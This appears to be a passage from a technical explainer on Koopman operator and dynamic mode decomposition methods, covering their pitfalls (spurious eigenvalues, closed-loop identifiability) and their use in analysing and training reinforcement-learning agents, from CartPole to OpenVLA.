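Most nonlinear systems have no convenient finite list of functions in which each function's next value is a linear combination of the functions in the list. If y′ contained y² instead of x², the next value of y² would involve y³ and y⁴, whose next values would involve still higher powers. A finite list would omit some of these powers, so the linear model built from it would have some error.

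A longer list is not always better. Mezić and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the worked system:

x₁′ = 0.9x₁, x₂′ = 0.4(sin x₂ + x₁²) + 0.01x₂².

With the observables 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁², the worst one-step error for any combination of them is 4.8%. Adding x₂² raises it to 82.3%. The one-step error for x₂ itself does not rise on the data used for fitting, but the model predicts x₂² badly and uses that prediction in later steps.

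The same problem appeared in their tests on the Duffing oscillator, in which a damped mass settles at one of two resting points. Of three kinds of observables, polynomials had the lowest average one-step error but predicted long trajectories poorly. One partial remedy is to recalculate all the observables from the predicted state every few steps, so that x² is again the square of x.

A poor list can also produce spurious eigenvalues, which do not belong to the real system. Suppose an investigator fits the worked system with only x and y, using unlimited data in which x and y are independent and uniformly distributed, x from −1 to 1 and y from 0 to 0.5. Least squares then gives y′ = 1.5y. The missing x² term always increases y, and y is always positive in these data, so the omission inflates the coefficient of y. An eigenvalue of 1.5 would mean that y grows by 50% per step, but every trajectory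 of the real system decays to zero.

A fit can also miss true eigenvalues if the recordings cover too few states. If they contain only states on the parabola y = 3.23x², the same fit gives y′ = 0.81y and misses the eigenvalue 0.5. This is a particular risk for a well-trained policy, because it may spend nearly all its time in the slow part of the motion. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) lists both problems and adds that a matrix always has a discrete set of eigenvalues, even when the true operator has a continuous range of them, as it can in chaotic systems.

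### Checking eigenvalues and predictions

A residual check tests each eigenvalue λ with its proposed eigenfunction g. It measures how far g is from following its own rule:

residual = ‖Kg − λg‖ / ‖g‖,

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over the data. For the false eigenvalue 1.5, with g = y, the residual is 1.18, so the error is larger than the eigenfunction itself. For 0.5 and y − 3.23x², it is 0.

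*Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems* (2021) introduced this test as Residual DMD. The method calculates one matrix that EDMD does not, which measures the size of Kg, including the part that the chosen observables can't express. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) describes a clean-up step that discards every eigenvalue whose residual exceeds a chosen limit. This removes false eigenvalues but can't supply missing ones. If there are at least as many observables as recorded transitions, the model can fit the recordings perfectly and make every residual zero, so the investigator should calculate the residuals on other data.

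Held-out prediction tests the whole model. The investigator fits the model to some trajectories and uses it to predict others many steps ahead, including some that start far from the fitted ones. The false model above would predict that y grows more than fiftyfold in ten steps, so a single new trajectory would expose the mistake.

### Several places to settle

Better observables can't remove every error, but some nonlinear systems with several isolated equilibria do have exact finite linear models. In *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (2023), Arathoon and Kvalheim constructed smooth examples with any finite number of such equilibria. Brunton and colleagues had argued that no finite linear model that includes the state can represent a system with several equilibria, because a linear system has only one. That claim was too broad, since a linear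 system can also have, for example, a whole line of equilibria.

*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) gives conditions under which the obstacle exists. If all trajectories in a connected region stay bounded and approach one of several (at most countably many) limit sets, such as equilibria or cycles, then no finite linear model can have observables that are both continuous and one-to-one on that region. One-to-one means that different states always have different values. The result doesn't apply to the counterexample because some of its trajectories are unbounded.

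The system dx/dt = x − x³ shows why. It has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. A trajectory that starts exactly at 0 stays there, but one that starts slightly to the right converges to 1. If the observables are continuous, they have almost the same values at these two starting points. In a linear model with bounded trajectories, two trajectories that start very close together stay close forever. The observables must therefore have the same values at 0 and 1, and by the same argument at −1, so the model represents all three equilibria as the same state.

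A separate model for each region avoids the problem. For positive x, the observable x⁻² − 1 evolves exactly linearly, decaying at a rate of 2, but it becomes infinite at x = 0. A repeating cycle, such as a robot's gait, does not by itself rule out an exact linear model. Liu and colleagues give a system that settles into circular motion and has an exact three-variable linear model everywhere except at the centre of the circle.

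More data doesn't help, because Liu and colleagues proved that with enough data and short enough time steps, no continuous observables that give a perfect fit can distinguish any two of the limit sets. Approximate models can still be useful. For the Duffing oscillator, Mezić and colleagues used the sign of one fitted eigenfunction to estimate which resting point each starting point leads to, though they needed 10,000 samples and hundreds of observables to do so reliably.

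This matters for policies because a failure is often a second long-term behaviour that the system can settle into, such as the pendulum rotating endlessly. A single linear model can easily miss that behaviour, especially if the recordings contain only successful runs.

### Why a fixed policy hides the effect of its actions

Models with actions as inputs have a further problem. Suppose the machine

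z′ = 1.2z + u

always runs under the policy u = −0.5z. Every recording then satisfies z′ = 0.7z, and any A and B with A − 0.5B = 0.7 fit equally well. The true values, A = 1.2 and B = 1, are one solution. Another is A = 0.7 and B = 0, which would mean that the actions do nothing. The usual least-squares software picks the solution with the smallest numbers, A = 0.56 and B = −0.28. It would lead an engineer to believe that the machine settles without control and that pushing it right moves it left.

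Proctor and colleagues give a similar example, in which a variable that grows by 50% per step appears to halve under the policy u = −x. Their method recovers the true factor of 1.5, but only because they supply B. In the machine above, if we knew that B = 1, we could likewise recover A = 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, consider all the systems that could have produced a given set of data. A conclusion is safe only if it holds for every one of them. Here, all of them settle under the recorded policy, so the data do prove that the closed loop is stable, but they leave open whether the machine would settle on its own.

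For noise-free data, A and B are unique only if the recorded observables and actions together vary in n + m independent directions, where n is the number of observables and m the number of action variables. Under a linear policy they vary in at most n, because each action variable is a linear combination of the observables. A neural-network policy is nonlinear, so the fit may still have a unique solution. That solution depends on the part of the action that a linear combination of the observables can't reproduce, and it can become less reliable as observables are added and that part shrinks.

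Adding variation to the actions solves the problem in the example. At z = 1, the policy chooses −0.5 and the next state is 0.7. If the action is changed to −0.4, the next state is 0.8. Increasing the action by 0.1 raises the next state by 0.1, so B = 1 and A = 1.2. Policies that sample their actions at random, as PPO policies often do, already supply some of this variation, as long as the recordings contain the actions actually taken. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that a sufficiently varied test signal makes a class of linear systems identifiable under feedback, and that the signal can be unnecessary if the controller is complex enough or delayed.

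Even varied actions may not reveal how the whole system behaves. For example, if part of the system starts at zero and no action can move it, the recordings contain no information about how that part would behave. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) examines such cases, in which two systems can't be distinguished whatever inputs are chosen.

Noise causes a different error. Dahdah and Forbes (2023), in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, point out that feedback makes the actions depend on earlier disturbances, which can bias a fit that treats the actions as independent inputs. Their method fits models of the closed loop and the uncontrolled system together, using the known controller and the target signal sent to it. They demonstrated it on a real inverted pendulum. The method assumes a linear controller, so it would need changes for a neural network.

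They also recommend judging the model by its predictions with the controller running, because even an accurate model of an unstable system can have errors that grow without limit when the model runs alone. This is a sensible test of overall accuracy, but it can't separate the effects of A and B if the policy stays the same. The wrong model with A = 0.56 and B = −0.28 has no residual error and predicts every new recording under u = −0.5z perfectly. Switching off the action at z = 1 reveals the error, since the model predicts 0.56 and the machine moves to 1.2.

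## Koopman models of trained agents, from CartPole to a robot model

Redman fitted models of the form z′ = Az + Bu to trained agents to test whether one can learn more about an agent's behaviour from a few numbers calculated from A and B than from its reward. But such a model can fit every recording of a policy and still be wrong about what the actions do.

The agents learned three tasks with discrete actions: LunarLander, the pole-balancing task CartPole, and Acrobot. In Acrobot, a two-link arm hangs from a fixed point, with a motor only at the joint between the links, and the agent has to swing the free end above a line as fast as it can. Redman trained agents with PPO and A2C, in 25 runs each, and recorded 100 trials at each of several checkpoints during training. For each checkpoint, Redman fitted A and B to the recorded actions and the time-delayed states.

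### Stability and controllability

The study measures two numbers throughout training. One is the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue of A, which is below 1 if every quantity the model tracks decays to zero when the action is zero.

The other number comes from the controllability matrix,

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B],

where n is the number of observables. Its columns show where a single push has moved the observables after one step, two steps and so on. The rank of the matrix counts the independent directions among these columns, and dividing by the largest possible rank gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose A multiplies one observable by 0.9 and another by 0.5. If the action moves only the first, the columns are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), so the rank is 1 and the normalised rank is 0.5. If the action moves both equally, the columns are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), and the normalised rank is 1.

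A high rank means that some sequence of actions could steer the fitted model anywhere, whether or not the policy steers well. The rank also doesn't measure how strongly an action affects the model. In the example, it would still be 2 if the action moved the second observable by only 0.001. Noise alone can produce an effect that small, so the computed rank depends on the threshold below which the software treats a direction as zero.

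| Task | PPO during training | A2C during training |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | More stable, more controllable | Less stable at first, and in need of more training |
| Acrobot | More transient, more controllable | Fast change in the eigenvalue, early lead in reward |
| LunarLander | More stable, more controllable | Faster change in the eigenvalue than with PPO |

After 6,000 training epochs on Acrobot, the PPO and A2C agents earned similar rewards, but their normalised ranks were very different. Pushing the arm in mid-swing and comparing how the two kinds of agent recover would show whether the difference in rank has any practical effect.

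"More stable" and "more transient" both mean a smaller eigenvalue. In LunarLander, Redman interprets this as disturbances dying away, which a landing craft needs. In Acrobot, an arm that settles has failed, so the smaller eigenvalue counts as useful transience, meaning that the arm soon leaves its earlier motion behind. This interpretation is reasonable, but it is easy to make once the result is known. Swings that keep getting higher would normally produce an eigenvalue above 1, so a larger eigenvalue could just as easily have been described as a success. The measure would be more convincing if someone stated, before training on a new task, whether a smaller or larger eigenvalue would count as progress.

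### Movement while the reward stood still

In CartPole, both numbers kept changing while A2C's reward stayed flat, and the reward rose later in training. Redman suggests that the numbers could serve as hidden progress measures, which change while an agent's performance seems stuck. A developer could use them to decide whether to continue a stalled training run.

The reward in CartPole is the number of steps the pole stays up, so a flat reward means the average trial was no longer than before. Longer recordings therefore can't explain why the numbers changed. The agents were probably behaving differently in a way the reward didn't measure.

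Saying that either number predicts improvement is a stronger claim. A2C's stability in CartPole initially moved in the wrong direction, so a developer who saw this would have had reason to expect trouble. To support the claim, one would need a rule fixed in advance, such as "if the normalised rank rises by 0.1 between two checkpoints, the reward will rise before the next one", and new runs to test it on. These would have to include runs where the reward doesn't improve, because if every run improves in the end, the number of training steps or anything else that drifts during training also "predicts" the improvement.

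The rule would also have to outperform signals that training already produces, such as the critic's error or the randomness of the policy. With 25 runs per algorithm, one could check whether the runs in which the numbers changed earliest were also the first to improve, which average curves can't show. More frequent checkpoints would also help, since Redman used only a few and acknowledges that they may miss changes at particular stages of training.

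### Does A describe the policy or the environment?

The cart, the pole and gravity are the same at every checkpoint. If A described only the environment, as intended, and did so accurately everywhere, it would not change during training. The changes must come from the policy, which can happen in at least two ways.

The policy determines which states the recordings cover. For the pendulum from the earlier sections, simulated in the training simulator with its motor off, a linear model fitted near the upright position has a largest eigenvalue of 1.21, because the pendulum falls away from that position, while a model fitted near the bottom has eigenvalues of size 1.00. As an agent learns to hold the pendulum up, A could therefore appear less stable simply because the recordings come from near the upright position.

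The fit can also mix the policy's feedback into A. The machine z′ = 1.2z + u shows how far this can go. If the policy is linear and the software picks the solution with the smallest numbers, as before, a stronger policy gives a smaller A:

| Policy | True A | Fitted A | Fitted B | True closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.3z | 1.2 | 0.83 | −0.25 | z′ = 0.9z |
| u = −0.5z | 1.2 | 0.56 | −0.28 | z′ = 0.7z |
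| u = −0.9z | 1.2 | 0.17 | −0.15 | z′ = 0.3z |

The fitted A is incorrect for the machine in every case, but it falls as the closed loop becomes more stable, so a number like this could still be a useful sign of progress. Redman's agents choose between discrete actions, which are not a linear function of the state, so their models need not be this inaccurate, though some mixing is still possible. Dahdah and Forbes add that penalising large coefficients in the fit can make an unstable system look stable.

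Rozwood, Mehrez and colleagues (2024), in *Koopman-Assisted Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two Koopman operators. One advances the observables under a fixed action, and the other under a fixed policy. They agree in any state where the policy chooses that action, but not necessarily elsewhere. The fixed-policy operator is the natural choice for describing an agent's behaviour, and one can fit it without using the actions.

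An experiment could separate the two explanations. At each checkpoint, the investigator would start the simulator in states that the policy visits, apply the same random actions for a few steps, and refit A. If A still changed across checkpoints, the agent would be visiting different parts of the environment; if not, the earlier changes would have come from feedback.

### Predicting how an agent copes with change

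In *Koopman-Based Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Wireless Communications*, Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2025) use a linear model of the closed loop to estimate how badly an agent could do in an altered environment. Their agent steers a drone that provides a radio link to 20 people moving on the ground. They compare PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

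They fitted one matrix K that advances the average state and another that gives the average action. They represent a change in the environment as a disturbance w added to the state at every step. The deviation d from the original motion then follows

d′ = Kd + w.

The H∞ norm measures the worst amplification of w at any frequency ω. It is the largest singular value of (e^(iω)I − K)⁻¹ over all ω, where I is the identity matrix. For the one-variable system d′ = 0.9d + w, the norm is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a constant disturbance of 1 eventually causes a deviation of 10. If the reward changes at a limited rate with the state and action, the norm also limits how much return the agent can lose.

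Termehchi and colleagues report a norm of 2,914 for SAC and 14,545 for PPO, which suggests that SAC should cope better with changed conditions. When they varied the speed of the people, the radio noise and how much of the signal the air absorbs, PPO's reward fell more, as expected.

The published eigenvalues don't support this argument, however. All five listed for each agent are slightly larger than 1 in size, and the formula doesn't give a valid limit in that case. For d′ = 1.01d + w it gives a limit of 100, but the effect of a single push of size 1 passes 100 after 463 steps and keeps growing. PPO's largest eigenvalue, about 1.000122 in size, would mean 1,500-fold growth over the 60,000 steps used for the fit. The drone's service area is only 100 by 100 metres, so this growth is more likely an error in the fit than a property of the agent.

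The reported norm for SAC also conflicts with its eigenvalues. The formula's value must be at least 1 divided by the distance from any eigenvalue to the unit circle. For PPO this gives at least 12,500, which is consistent with the reported norm. For SAC it gives at least 206,000, about 70 times the reported norm. Checking too few frequencies could explain the discrepancy, because it can miss a sharp peak. The published ranking is therefore unsupported, although these lower limits don't prove that PPO should rank above SAC.

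The experiment with altered conditions is still evidence that SAC was more robust on this task. Even if the numbers were right, it would be only weak evidence that the norm predicts robustness, because there are only two ways to rank two agents.

### Comparing agents with memory

Koopman methods can also describe the activity inside a network. In an agent with memory, z can stand for the activations of its recurrent network and u for what the agent observes. The matrix A then describes how the network's activity develops by itself, and B describes how observations change it.

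Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, compare two such networks by fitting A and B to each. Two networks can do the same thing with differently arranged units, so the method first looks for the rotation C (reflections are also allowed) that best aligns them. The distance between the networks is what remains:

min over C of Σᵢ ‖C A₁ⁱB₁ − A₂ⁱB₂‖².

The terms AⁱB are the columns of the controllability matrix. Once C is known, the method can also compare the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately.

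A plain least-squares fit can distort B when recordings cover only part of a network, because an input may first affect an unrecorded unit and reach the recorded ones a step later. Huang and colleagues therefore use a method that reconstructs the hidden part from past inputs and activity. They tested it on simulated networks, recording two of each network's 20 variables. Some networks shared the same A and others the same B. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, the plain fit scored 0.19 at sorting networks by B, and their method scored 0.83. For A, the scores were 0.68 and 0.94.

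They then trained 15 agents to follow an odour to its source in a turbulent wind, as flies do. The five best agents found the source in 20% to 65% of trials, and the five worst never did. The best agents responded to their inputs in similar ways, and differently from the worst agents. The researchers compare this to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ. Odour and wind influenced more independent directions of the network's activity in the best agents than in the worst. The networks' intrinsic dynamics, described by A, did not differ significantly between the groups.

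The sample is small, with five agents per group. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that feedback can make A and B hard to separate. This task involves such feedback, because what a fly smells depends on where it has just flown.

*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (Mai and Clarke, 2026) applied the method to 100 agents that control simulated walking and swimming robots. Each agent had a reservoir, a recurrent network whose connections stay fixed, and PPO trained only the policy that reads its activity. The reservoirs differed in how their units were grouped and connected. Returns varied widely, from 221 to 3,010 on Hopper, but differences in structure did not predict differences in return. Across all 4,950 pairs of reservoirs, the correlation never exceeded 0.012 in absolute value. Mai and Clarke trained each agent only once, so an unknown part of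 the variation is due to luck in training.

They report that the ten best agents had similar intrinsic and input-driven dynamics, while the ten worst were more scattered. This is puzzling because training never changed the reservoirs, so it can't have made them alike. A likely explanation is that successful robots move in similar ways and so feed similar observations to their reservoirs. If so, the fitted A partly reflects what the agent experienced, as it may in Redman's study.

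The reconstruction method also failed on these reservoirs, with distances above a million, so Mai and Clarke used the plain fit. This failure matters less here than in Huang's tests because Mai and Clarke could record every unit.

### Probing a large robot model

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a much larger network has a world model, meaning some internal knowledge of how a scene will change. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and turns a camera image and a written instruction into a movement of a robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. The paper treats this training as a special case of policy-based reinforcement learning, though imitation of this kind uses no reward.

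The study represents each scene by its embedding e, the vector that the network's image-processing part produces from the picture. Under a fixed policy, each embedding leads to the next, e′ = F(e), so a Koopman operator exists. Every activation in a middle layer is a function of e, so it can serve as an observable. The study proves that, with unlimited data, linear combinations of these observables can predict any later quantity with an error that shrinks to zero as the list of observables grows.

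This motivates using linear probes, but it isn't evidence about OpenVLA. The proof relies on the list growing until combinations of its members can approximate any function of the scene. Any list with that property would work, even one unrelated to the network. Experiments are needed to determine whether a few thousand real activations are enough.

Consecutive embeddings are almost identical, so predicting the next one would be too easy. The researchers instead trained probes to predict the change

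Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks in four groups, and activations from four layers. The table shows the best probe's R² on held-out data.

| Task group | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Different goals | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
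| Different objects | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Different positions | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Part of this success requires no knowledge of the future. If the later scene were completely unrelated to the present one, the change would still contain −e(t), which a probe can work out from the present scene, and R² would be 0.5. The figures for 30 steps are not far above that. All 123 probes with a positive R² passed tests in which the researchers shuffled the answers, but those tests do not rule out this effect.

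The comparison with a baseline is more informative. Probes given only the current embedding always did worse than the best probes with access to activations, usually by a clear margin. But in 12 of the table's 16 cases, the best probe was given both the activations and the embedding, so it had more information than the baseline. The activations may also contain the movement OpenVLA is about to make. If they show that the arm will move left, a probe can use that to predict much of the change in the picture, even if the network itself predicts nothing. Giving the baseline the chosen action as well as the embedding would test this.

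An early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed little sign of a world model, and its embeddings sometimes did better than its activations, so it is less likely that any large network would produce the same result. However, versions fine-tuned on the LIBERO tasks showed a smaller advantage over the baseline than the original did. The paper concludes that broad training matters. If so, the probes do not measure how well a network has been prepared for its task.

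The study also does not show that OpenVLA uses this information. Changing the activations and watching the arm would test that, but the researchers had averaged the activations over all parts of the image, which ruled this out. They propose, but have not built, a safety check in which a person sees the predicted change in readable terms and can veto the movement.

### Koopman models as part of training

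Other researchers use Koopman models to train better agents rather than to explain existing ones. *KIPPO* (2025) adds a second network to PPO. This network converts the state into a longer list of numbers whose changes are approximately linear, and the policy works from that list. Across several control tasks, average returns were 6% to 60% higher than with ordinary PPO and varied 26% to 91% less. The policy is still a neural network, so its decisions are no easier to follow.

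Rozwood and colleagues use Koopman models to calculate values. With a fixed deterministic policy and K as its Koopman operator, the value function satisfies V = r + γKV, so

V = (I − γK)⁻¹ r,

where r is the reward as a function of the state. They built two training algorithms around this relation and matched or outperformed SAC on four test systems, including a simulated fluid flow. They also warn that such methods depend heavily on the choice of observables.

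The same formula can help explain a policy that someone else has trained. In the first example of a controller, the deviation followed s′ = 0.99s, each step cost s² and γ was 0.9. The observable s² shrinks by a factor of 0.9801 per step, so

V(s) = −s² / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9801) ≈ −8.5 s²,

the value given there. An investigator with recordings, a known reward and a good linear model of the closed loop can thus draw a value map without having the critic.
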